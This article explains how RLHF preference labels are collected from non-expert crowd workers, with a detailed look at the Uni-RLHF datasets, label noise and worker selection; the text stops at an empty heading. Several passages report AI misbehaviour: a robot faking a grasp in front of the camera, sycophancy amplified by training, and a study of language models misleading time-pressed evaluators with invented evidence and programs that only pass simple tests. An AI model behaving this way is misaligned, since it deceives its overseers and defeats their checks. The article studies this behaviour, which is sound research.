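# Collecting reinforcement learning feedback from crowd workers without expertise: recruitment, instructions, quality checks and filtering

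## What the workers judge and how their answers train a system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two examples of what the system has done and picks the better one. Researchers fit a scoring model to thousands of these choices, then train the system to produce behaviour that scores well. They first used the method on simulated robots and video games, and later on language models. The judges are often paid workers with no training in machine learning or in the field they are judging. The quality of the finished system depends partly on how a project recruits, instructs and checks these workers, and on which of their answers it keeps.

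In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward, with no human judging what it does. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for other tasks somebody has to write one, which is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. If the formula gives more reward for fewer objects on the table, the robot can get the highest reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

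Their alternative was to learn the reward from comparisons, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor define. The best-known case is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. This is one anecdote, and the researchers judged the flips themselves, so it shows why the method is appealing but doesn't reliably measure its advantage.

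An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. Christiano and colleagues' workers judged less than 1% of what their agents did, and a reward model, trained on the workers' choices to score behaviour, scored the rest. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent marks. Choosing the better of two behaviours doesn't require a numerical scale, which a worker may apply differently by the afternoon.

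### Two clips and two answers

One robot in the 2017 experiments was a simulated walker. A worker saw two segments, clips of the robot's behaviour lasting one to two seconds each, and chose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions defined the robot's centre as the joint where its three limbs meet. The first priority was for the centre to move to the right, and if the clips were about equal on that, the worker was to choose the one with the higher centre. A clip in which the walker lurches to the right and ends in a crouch is therefore better than one in which it stands tall and goes nowhere. Workers can judge this without knowing any robotics, and across the tasks they answered the average query in three to five seconds.

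A chatbot comparison has the same form and is a good deal harder. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model tuned to do what users ask. They print two answers to the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. In one, from the older GPT-3, the pumpkin is a strong magnet and the cannonball bounces off it. In the other, from InstructGPT, there is no way to predict the outcome accurately, because it depends on the size of the ball, its speed, the distance and so on, though the pumpkin may crack, fall over or be obliterated. (The paper shows this pair to illustrate the models' faults; it is not an item from the workers' queue.)

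The magnet answer is false, so workers should prefer the hedging answer. If they instead compare the hedging answer with a third one, "it would smash to pieces", the choice depends on whether they see the hedging as caution or evasion. Ouyang and colleagues remark that the pumpkin would probably explode. Their workers had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against each other, and the priorities changed during the project. Helpfulness came first when workers labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first when they judged the final models, so the same pair of answers could properly get opposite labels at different stages. Two sentences of instruction settle most cases for the walker, while the chatbot instructions fill a page and still end by telling workers to use their best judgement.

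### From a label to a reward

Each choice becomes a preference label, a record that a worker found one of two outputs better, or found them equal. To learn from it, the reward model gives each output a score, R. For a clip, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment; for a chatbot it is one number for the whole answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then turns two scores into the probability that a worker prefers A to B:

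$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' labels more probable. It reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label the worker chose. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives A a 0.73 chance of being picked. The loss is then −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the worker picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the worker picks B.

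The loss also makes each label change the score difference with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite answer. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, a label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, about 2.7 times as much. If A is the better output, one wrong label therefore cancels nearly three right ones. The ratio grows quickly with the gap, reaching about 20 at a score difference of 3. Accidental wrong labels therefore do more damage on obvious pairs than on close ones, which is a problem because bored workers stop looking carefully at obvious pairs.

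Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the worker answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. When the scores differ by 5, this assumption reduces the gradient on the score difference from a contrary label from 0.99 to about 0.11. They assumed the 10% rate rather than measuring it in their workers.

Ties can be included by writing each label as two weights: (1, 0) if A wins, (0, 1) if B wins and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same encoding for its crowd-labelled datasets. The loss for a tie is the average of the two losses above, 0.81 in our example, and it pulls the scores together. "Can't tell" is a different answer from a tie, and Christiano and colleagues left those comparisons out of the data. If a confused worker presses "tie" instead, the reward model is trained to treat the two clips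 as equally good.

The policy then trains against the reward model's scores. The 2017 system ran as a loop in which the agent practised, the program sent new pairs of clips to workers, and the reward model updated on their answers. When the researchers instead used only labels from the start of training, some agents playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally over and over. The early clips showed too little of the game for the reward model to learn to recognise winning play. For a chatbot, the "agent" is the language model. Ouyang and colleagues trained it first on answers that workers had written, then against the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by that first stage.

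In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Contractors who knew neither the robots nor the algorithm labelled six of the tasks, and one of the researchers labelled the other two. The researchers also tested scripted labels, which a program computes from the known reward function, and found human labels between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. On a four-legged robot the human labels did better, apparently because the instructions asked workers to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Atari games needed 5,500 labels, and human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level when trained on human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with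 human labels comes from a single training run, so these ratios are rough.

### Why two workers disagree

Ouyang and colleagues found that their workers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement surely comes from mistakes, but labels can be wrong or differ for three separate reasons, and a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Random error is the simplest kind. A worker presses the wrong key or looks away at the wrong second. These mistakes go in both directions, so more labels help. If workers would choose option A 73% of the time and a fifth of all labels then flip at random, A still wins 64% of the comparisons, though the score difference shrinks from 1 to 0.57. Taking the majority of several labels per item also works, within limits. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that a plain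 majority vote assumes that workers are equally reliable and err independently.

Workers' errors are not independent when they are systematic, because the same thing misleads everyone. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Ten more workers looking at the same picture would have made the same mistake, and a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. It helped when the researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth visible.

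Instructions can mislead people in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges about pumpkins partly because they told workers to reward humility about what one knows. Workers also bring shared biases of their own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to pick the longer of two answers, and others in which they rewarded sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a worker's state during the job also distort labels systematically, so some errors that look random may follow a pattern.

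Shared errors are worse than their frequency suggests, since training can amplify them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised training process that multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward. If a model flatters a mistaken user in 30% of its answers, and the reward model gives every flattering answer one extra point, all else being equal, the share of flattery rises to 54% at a training strength of 1 and 76% at a strength of 2. Real training only approximates this process, but in their computational experiments such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tried.

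Attentive workers can also disagree because their opinions differ, for example about whether a joke is offensive. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an objectively true label may not exist in sentiment analysis, artistic evaluation and even medical diagnosis. In such cases, a majority vote discards the disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model does not help much either, because a 60–40 split gives a score difference of 0.41 whether every worker is unsure or the same 40% of workers object every time. A project can keep the split as data, decide openly whose view should count, or narrow the question until it has an answer.

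The counts alone don't show the cause. Showing a worker the same pair again after a while helps to separate slips from opinions, because a worker should repeat an answer that reflects an opinion. Repetition doesn't expose errors that workers share. Finding those requires an outside check, such as an expert's answer or another camera angle.

### Why use non-experts at all

Developers use crowd workers mostly because they are affordable and there are many of them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. That estimate excludes the cost of recruiting and checking workers, and a chatbot answer takes far longer to judge than the two-second clips in that study. Ouyang and colleagues needed rankings for some 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers to each, and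 a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They screened, hired and trained about 40 contractors, but still had most comparisons labelled only once to save money.

For some questions, ordinary people are also the right people to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for workers. They may stand in for the designers, giving the answers the designers would give if they had the time. They may supply evidence, either about facts, where expertise matters, or about what a community thinks, where ordinary membership is enough. Or they may have their own authority, as a jury does, to decide how a system should behave. The walker's judges were stand-ins, and the researchers could overrule any of their labels, but when the question is what most people find offensive, overruling the workers defeats the purpose of asking them.

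The argument from ordinary people's views requires workers who resemble the population in question, and projects rarely meet this condition. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they acknowledge that these workers do not represent everyone the model affects. Cheap labels from whoever signs up are a reasonable way to extend a designer's judgement, but a poor way to measure public opinion.

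### The order of the work

The workers' role has to be defined first, because it determines what counts as a wrong answer, and every later step depends on that. The order of the other steps also matters, because later steps can't fix some early mistakes. For example, if an instruction misleads every worker in the same way, their answers will agree closely, and checking for agreement won't reveal the problem. A labelling project runs roughly as follows.

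1. Decide what the labels are for, what makes an output good, and who has the last word on it.
2. Choose the workers, and choose questions that they are able to answer.
3. Write the instructions and the worked examples, which are sample items with an expert's answer and the reasons for it.
4. Collect the labels, checking the workers along the way.
5. Measure how far the workers agree, and combine their labels where an item has several.
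6. Filter the dataset, removing labels, items or workers that look unreliable.
7. Train the reward model and then the policy, watch what the policy actually does, and collect new labels on the new behaviour.

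## A complete example: the Uni-RLHF datasets

The Uni-RLHF project followed nearly all of these steps with workers who knew nothing of the field. Yuan and colleagues, at Tianjin University and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, built labelling software, had crowd workers label 30 datasets with it, and trained policies on the results. They published the instructions, the size of each dataset and the scores of the policies. They published much less about how they checked the labels, and most of the open questions are about those checks.

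### The workers and their task

The team recruited about 100 people aged 18 to 45, from many professions and educational backgrounds. None had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers wanted conditions like those of an ordinary low-cost labelling job. They paid everyone but don't report the rate.

Most of the work used offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment itself, so the labelling can finish before training starts. Most of the recordings came from public benchmarks. The researchers made the driving recordings themselves by training policies to medium and expert skill in a simulator and saving 1,000 of their drives for each task.

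A worker watched two clips and chose left, right or equal. Under the instructions, workers could choose "equal" when the clips were about equally good or when they couldn't decide. There was no separate "can't tell" answer, so an undecided worker's "equal" counts as a tie in training.

Each task came with a description, the standards for judging, and five worked examples that the researchers had labelled and analysed in detail. For the Atari games, the instruction sheets also pointed workers to a video and recommended playing for at least ten minutes. The researchers don't report how many workers did this or whether it improved their labels.

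During collection, the researchers mixed in a small set of items that experts had already labelled, and used these to decide which labels to discard. They also checked incoming labels for recurring problems and revised the task descriptions. A revision can correct a misunderstanding that every worker shares, which removing individual workers can't do. But it may also leave early and late labels in one dataset following different descriptions. Nothing published indicates how often this happened or whether anyone redid the early labels.

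### How much they collected

| What the workers saw | Datasets | Comparisons | Steps per clip | Length on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, hopper and cheetah robots | 9 | 18,000 | 200 | 4 s |
| Ant robot in a maze | 6 | 12,000 | 200 | 4 s |
| Robot hand with a pen, door or hammer | 6 | 12,000 | 50 | 3.3 s |
| Driving | 3 | 6,000 | 50 | 3.3 s |
| Atari games | 5 | 10,000 | 40 | 2 s |
| Walker, judged on five attributes | 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 4 s |

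That makes 62,000 comparisons, with 2,000 for each of 29 datasets and 4,000 for the last one. Yuan and colleagues describe the collection as more than 15 million steps. A step is one moment of simulated time, and nobody labelled steps one by one. The figure probably comes from counting every step in both clips of every pair, which gives 16.2 million. Yuan and colleagues' conference slides list "15 million annotation", which overstates the number of comparisons by a factor of about 240.

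The number of tasks also needs some care. The walker, for example, counts three times, because the benchmark has three sets of walker recordings at different levels of skill, and workers used the same instructions for all three. The 30 datasets share 15 sheets of instructions. (The project website of Yuan and colleagues counts 32 tasks and doesn't explain the difference.)

A similar project may need surprisingly little labour. In the last dataset, workers compared each pair on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to a human, so 4,000 pairs needed 20,000 answers. This brings the total across all the datasets to 78,000 answers. If each answer took ten seconds, which is a guess, the whole collection took about 217 hours, or a little over two hours per worker. This estimate excludes the time spent on discarded labels, reading the instructions and playing the games.

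The published format holds one label for each pair of clips. The researchers don't report whether several workers judged the same pair in the main collection, and they give no agreement rate between workers. The only measure of accuracy is a comparison with experts on one driving task.

### The left-turn test

In this task a car has to turn left at a junction and reach the end of a particular lane. Experts first labelled 300 segments. Five workers then labelled 100 items each under three conditions: with the task description only, with the five worked examples added, and with both the examples and the filters. Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly with each addition and reached 98% agreement with the experts. They show the two lower accuracies only in a chart and don't discuss their size.

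The number of labels behind the 98% is uncertain. If all five workers judged 100 items in each condition, there were 500 labels per condition before filtering, and 98% would mean ten disagreements, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 99%. If only 100 labels were left after filtering, 98% would mean two disagreements, and the interval would start at 93%. Both intervals assume that the labels are independent, which they probably aren't, because they came from only five people.

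The rules of this task are unusually explicit. A car that finishes or avoids a crash beats one that doesn't. Otherwise the faster car wins, and workers may answer "equal" if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program could apply these rules to the simulator's records. Workers judging the walker had to decide whether a robot was "walking abnormally", which two careful people can disagree about. There's no good reason to expect 98% on the other 29 datasets, and the researchers don't report testing any of them.

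Even here, the speed rule may be hard to apply by eye. A clip covers five seconds of simulated driving, so a difference of 0.2 metres per second adds up to one metre. The cars that the researchers later trained on this task averaged about 10 metres per second, or 50 metres in a clip. It is unclear whether workers could see the speeds on the screen, which would have let them judge close cases by comparing two numbers. If they couldn't, the sample probably contained few close pairs, because 98% would be remarkable on those.

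The order of the conditions is also a problem. The same five people apparently worked under all three. They couldn't forget the worked examples once they had seen them, so they presumably started with the description only and reached the filtered condition last, after 200 items of practice that may have improved their work. A second group doing all 300 items with only the description would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice, but the researchers don't mention one.

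The filter complicates matters further because it selects for the same quantity that the test measures. Suppose four workers agree with the experts 95% of the time and a fifth only 70% of the time, for an average of 90%. Discarding the fifth worker's labels raises the average to 95%, even though no worker has become better at judging cars. The filter is still useful, since the remaining labels are closer to what the experts wanted. But the improvement depends on having a bad worker to remove, and a project with five similar workers would gain much less.

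Finally, the experts were the researchers themselves, who also wrote the worked examples, so high agreement shows that workers learned to apply the researchers' reading of the rules. In Coyne's terms, these workers stand in for the designers, here the researchers, so agreement with the researchers is the right target. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the researchers made in their own labels and taught through the examples.

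### What the filter removed

Yuan and colleagues write that they "discard labels that fall below the accuracy threshold". A single label is either right or wrong, so presumably they scored each worker or batch of work on the expert-labelled items and removed the whole batch if the score was low. The paper and its appendices don't give the threshold, the number of expert-labelled items or the number of discarded labels.

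It is also unclear when the filtering happened. The paper first describes two rounds of filtering after collection was complete, but the same section then describes only filters that ran during collection. The project website repeats the two rounds without explaining them, and the slides just list "added filters". The two rounds may have been the accuracy check and the search for recurring problems, applied to work as it came in, or they may have been a separate clean-up at the end that nobody documented.

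Each dataset has exactly 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons, but we can't tell from these sizes how the researchers handled discarded labels. Either they replaced them, or they collected extra, or the figures describe the data before filtering. The difference affects the cost, because a team that discards a fifth of its labels has to pay for 2,500 to end up with 2,000.

The researchers also don't report training any policy on unfiltered labels, so their results can show whether the finished datasets are usable, but not whether filtering made them usable. The filter might have turned a poor dataset into a usable one, or it might have removed a few labels that made no difference.

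### What the driving policies learned

To turn the labels into a policy, the researchers trained a reward model on them, used it to score every step of the recordings, and gave the scored recordings to an offline learning algorithm. They compared the outcome with two alternatives, one using the task reward (a hand-written formula) and the other using scripted labels based on that formula. They ran each version three times with different random starting points.

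The driving reward took several revisions and has eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal, minus 40 for a collision and minus 0.3 for each time step. The table gives the share of drives that succeeded.

| Driving task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
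| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On average, the crowd labels did as well as the formula, and nobody had to write eight terms. But the results differed widely between tasks. The formula did better on cruising and cut-ins, while the crowd labels did better on the left turn, which brought their average level with the formula's. Scripted labels did as badly on the left turn as the formula they came from, so the formula may be poorly suited to that task. In the paper's illustrated example, the car trained on the formula fails to slow down and hits the vehicle ahead, while the car trained on crowd labels stops and waits.

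The researchers describe the crowd-trained policy as more conservative and more inclined to follow rules, but their measurements only weakly support this. On the left turn, the crowd-trained car was slightly faster on average (10.0 metres per second against 9.8), and the ride comfort measures were similar on all three tasks.

The quality of the recorded drives also matters. Of the 1,000 drives for each task, 800 came from a car that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, and 200 from one that succeeded at least 95% of the time. Between 51% and 84% of the recorded drives were therefore successes, and nearly every figure in the table lies in that range. A policy that copied the recordings might do about as well. The paper has no result for plain copying or for a meaningless reward, so it's hard to tell how much any of the three rewards contributed.

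### Why the robot scores depend on the algorithm

The walker, hopper and cheetah run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Their scores use a scale on which a policy acting at random gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

The researchers tried three offline algorithms. Each has to keep the policy from choosing actions that don't appear in the recordings, because their consequences are unknown. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of such actions, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers its estimates of their value, and TD3BC penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions. The researchers also tried two kinds of reward model. The simpler one scores each moment separately. The other, a transformer (the type of network used in language models),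 takes earlier moments into account and gives some moments more weight than others.

| Average over nine MuJoCo datasets | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 81.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 |
| Scripted labels, simple reward model | 73.7 | 50.9 | 74.8 |
| Crowd labels, simple reward model | 73.3 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| Scripted labels, transformer | 69.9 | 52.1 | 63.3 |
| Crowd labels, transformer | 69.1 | 55.7 | 71.8 |

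With IQL and the simple reward model, agents trained on crowd labels scored 73.3 and those trained on scripted labels scored 73.7, a negligible difference. Both scored about eight points below agents trained on the task reward. Scripted labels contain no human mistakes, so most of that gap probably comes from having to learn a reward from 2,000 comparisons.

With TD3BC and the simple model, however, the crowd labels' score fell to 51.9, while the scripted labels scored 74.8. With TD3BC and the transformer, the same crowd labels scored 71.8, higher than the scripted labels did with that model. The first result alone would suggest that the workers had done a bad job, and the second that they had done better than the program. A policy's score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its labels unless several training methods give similar results.

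The researchers don't explain the fall. Some of it comes from individual runs that failed. On one walker dataset, runs using crowd labels averaged 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1, as two runs near 109 and one near 6 would produce. But a single failed run can't explain all of the fall, because on another walker dataset runs using crowd labels averaged 26.3 with a standard deviation of only 13.5, against an average of 86.0 with scripted labels.

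Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable with crowd labels and does better on average. In the table, this holds for CQL and TD3BC but not for IQL. On one hopper dataset, IQL's score with crowd labels dropped from 87.1 to 22.7 when the transformer replaced the simple model.

A smaller experiment gives some idea of how many labels a task needs. The researchers collected new crowd labels for the same hopper dataset, 100 at a time, and trained with IQL and the simple model. The policy scored 42.8 with 100 randomly chosen pairs, 87.1 with the full set of 2,000 labels, and 97.4 with the task reward. When the researchers chose most of the 100 pairs because several reward models disagreed on them, the policy scored 63.3, which made up almost half of the difference between 42.8 and 87.1.

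### The Atari games

In all five games, policies trained on crowd labels had a higher average score than policies trained on scripted labels. In three games the difference was small compared with the variation between runs: 64.5 with crowd labels against 62.4 with scripted labels in Boxing, 191.5 against 189.5 in the racing game Enduro, and 18.6 against 18.5 in Pong. The difference was larger in Q*bert, 11,302 against 8,171, but there were only three scripted runs, with a standard deviation of 2,388. The difference was clearest in Breakout, 33.5 against 3.0.

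The crowd labels came out ahead in all five games, which would happen one time in 32 if the two kinds of label were equally good, so the result is mild evidence in the workers' favour. The researchers suggest that people notice details which the score leaves out. This is plausible in Breakout, because a player may break no bricks in two seconds, and the score is then the same whether the paddle moves towards the ball or away from it. Even so, the task reward averaged 79.9, more than twice the crowd labels' result, although its runs varied enormously.

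Christiano and colleagues' agent had failed at Q*bert when it learned from human labels. Ten minutes of play may have helped these workers understand the clips. But the new policy also learned from recordings of a reasonably competent player, while the earlier agent had to explore the game on its own, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of having workers play first.

### Problems with the measurements

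All of the robot and game scores come from the original task reward. This puts the crowd labels at a disadvantage wherever workers were told to judge by something else. For example, workers judging the walker had to prefer a normal gait to a longer distance, and a policy that follows this preference may score lower. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a measure of what people wanted.

The dataset on the walker's five attributes allowed a more direct test. The researchers trained a policy that takes a target for each attribute. They set the target for resemblance to a human at 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, and showed one clip from each to five people who didn't know the settings. All five picked the 1.0 clip as the most human, and four picked the 0.1 clip as the least human. Five people guessing at random would all pick the 1.0 clip one time in 243. The policy had clearly learned something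 about human movement, but the test used only three clips, and the researchers don't describe how they chose them.

They also trained a walker to do repeated front flips using 200 human comparisons, collecting new labels as its behaviour changed. As with the backflip in the 2017 work, the evidence is a video, with no score to compare.

Some of the printed figures look like copying errors. For the walker, the task-reward scores under TD3BC are identical to those under IQL on all three datasets, including the standard deviations. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the TD3BC average of 76.5 is doubtful. Two of the three ant maze scores in the experiment on choosing pairs also appear in the main results, where they belong to different experiments with 2,000 labels. The hopper scores above don't have this problem.

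The paper gives crowd-label scores for three expert recordings of the robot hand, but neither the list of labelled datasets nor the instructions include those recordings. Perhaps the researchers reused reward models from the other hand datasets. The three recordings contribute 71% of the summed scores used to calculate the hand's average with IQL, crowd labels and the simple model. They are also a weak test of labels, because a policy can do well on expert recordings by copying them. The researchers left expert recordings out of their Atari experiments for this reason.

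### Later use of the labels

Other researchers have since trained on the released labels. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a different kind of reward model and tests it on both the crowd and the scripted labels, with the same three algorithms, for the MuJoCo robots and the robot hand. It refers readers to the original project for a description of the data. Researchers can use the shared data to compare reward models without hiring new workers, but any mistakes in the labels carry over to every later comparison.

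In a separate experiment, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (*It's Complicated*) collected crowd labels for a simulated robot that had to stand, walk and run, and compared them with labels from a program. Policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels didn't agree strongly. High agreement with an expert, such as the 98% here, is therefore not always necessary for a good policy, and the TD3BC results make it doubtful that it is sufficient.

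The missing accuracy figures for the Uni-RLHF labels would take little work to obtain. An expert could relabel 100 pairs for each of the 15 instruction sheets, a total of 1,500 comparisons, which is about as many as the left-turn test seems to have used on one task.

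## Choosing the workers and the questions they can answer

A project has to choose its workers and its questions together. Non-experts are good at questions when everything they need is on the screen and they can take it in within a few seconds. The Uni-RLHF workers, for example, had no background in robotics but could see whether a car had crashed. Non-experts do much worse when the answer requires prior study or half an hour of thought.

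### Progress that anyone can see

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) had a group of volunteers help train a simulated robot arm to open a sliding door, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in a kitchen. Each volunteer was shown two still pictures and asked which was closer to the finished task. Anyone unsure could click "I don't know". The instructions were one paragraph long and came with a video of a successful run and a couple of examples.

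The 109 volunteers were unpaid acquaintances of the research team, aged from 18 to over 65 and living in 13 countries. The researchers asked each of them for 30 labels, which took about two minutes, or four seconds a pair. They collected 2,678 labels, an average of 25 per person, from less than four hours of total work. Torne and colleagues call this crowdsourcing, but most of the volunteers had a degree and all knew someone on the project, so they were probably more willing to concentrate than strangers would be.

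The robot learned better from the volunteers' labels than from either scripted labels, which came from a fairly crude formula for progress, or 1,670 labels from only four people. The researchers conclude that a wider variety of judges did no harm. That seems fair, but the larger group also gave 60% more labels, so the comparison can't show that variety helped.

The training method also tolerated wrong labels unusually well. In ordinary RLHF, a wrong label changes the reward, and the policy then trains towards the wrong goal. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the method of Torne and colleagues, the labels only influence where the robot explores. A model uses the labels to estimate how far each situation is from the goal. The robot returns to a promising situation it has reached before and tries random actions from there. Its policy then trains on these attempts, treating each situation the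 robot reached as if it had been the goal. For example, a run that ended with the microwave half open is used as a correct example of how to open it halfway.

A wrong label therefore sends the robot to explore a useless place, but doesn't teach it that this place is the goal. When the researchers added errors to scripted labels, training took longer but still succeeded. The kitchen experiment is good evidence that casual volunteers can recognise progress, but weaker evidence that their labels would make a good reward.

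In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of judge by using labels from four sources to train a simulated agent to cross four rooms joined by narrow doors.

| Who labelled | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks | 66 | 445 |
| Members of a university mailing list, mostly trained in computer science or robotics | 29 | 752 |
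| An acquaintance with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
| An expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from every source, and the researchers report, based on a single chart, that non-expert labels did not reduce performance. The groups also differed in size and in the number of labels, and the paper gives no accuracy for any of them. The lay judge may have made twice as many mistakes as the expert without a visible effect on the results, because this method also uses labels only to guide exploration.

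Marketplace workers then did the same job for two real robots. Forty workers gave 453 labels over eight hours to a wheeled robot crossing a living room, and 22 gave 200 labels in an hour to a robot arm pushing a bowl. Both robots had started from about ten demonstrations by a human operator, so the workers were improving a partly trained policy.

Workers can disagree even about which of two pictures shows the agent closer to its goal. Suppose the agent is a metre from the goal in both, but in one of them there's a wall in between. Someone who judges by straight-line distance will call it a tie, while someone who traces the route through the doors will choose the picture without the wall. The scripted labels in the four-room task were based on the route around the walls. Workers can judge distance this way without training, but they need to be told that "closer" means a shorter walking route.

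### When the worker runs out of time

Language models can produce long answers that look right, and checking one may take far more time than a project will pay for. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators who had to decide quickly. Their evaluators were better qualified than most crowd workers. For a reading task they hired 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and for a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering.

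The reading evaluators saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes, although the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The programming evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

Each group judged answers from a model before and after RLHF. In the table, a "wrong answer accepted" is an incorrect answer that the evaluator called correct, counted only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

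| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 points, but their correctness barely changed. In the first reading condition, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model reportedly defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model was trained to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. It learned to write incorrect programs that passed such tests.

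Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the training half of this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they attribute much of the effect to bugs. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explains that the training program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so in most cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story either, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good.

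The critics repeated the training for one of the three conditions with a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy then rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell sharply, yet the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So the missing text mattered a lot but probably wasn't the whole explanation. In their reply, the original researchers defend the set-up as realistic because RL software often makes such cuts and people with little time can't check long texts. The critics accept that RLHF can teach models to mislead, but doubt that this experiment measures how often standard training does so. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

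*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar result from a different experiment. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on a benchmark of sales situations it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more frequent. These figures don't show how many readers the answers would fool.

The dispute mostly doesn't affect the reading figures from before the model was trained against any reward, and these are the more useful figures for choosing workers. Educated native speakers judging the model at that stage were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers came from three to five people per question who had no time limit, so the questions were within human ability and most of the difference was probably due to time.

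Hiring more people at three minutes each is an expensive way to fix this. If every evaluator were right 59% of the time and erred independently, a majority of three would be right 63% of the time, and reaching 90% would take about 50 people. When evaluators are wrong more than half the time, as in the first condition after RLHF, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Giving one person the 15 minutes would be cheaper. Researchers could also ask a smaller question, such as whether a quotation in the argument appears in the story, which a worker can answer with one search.

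### When the worker lacks the knowledge

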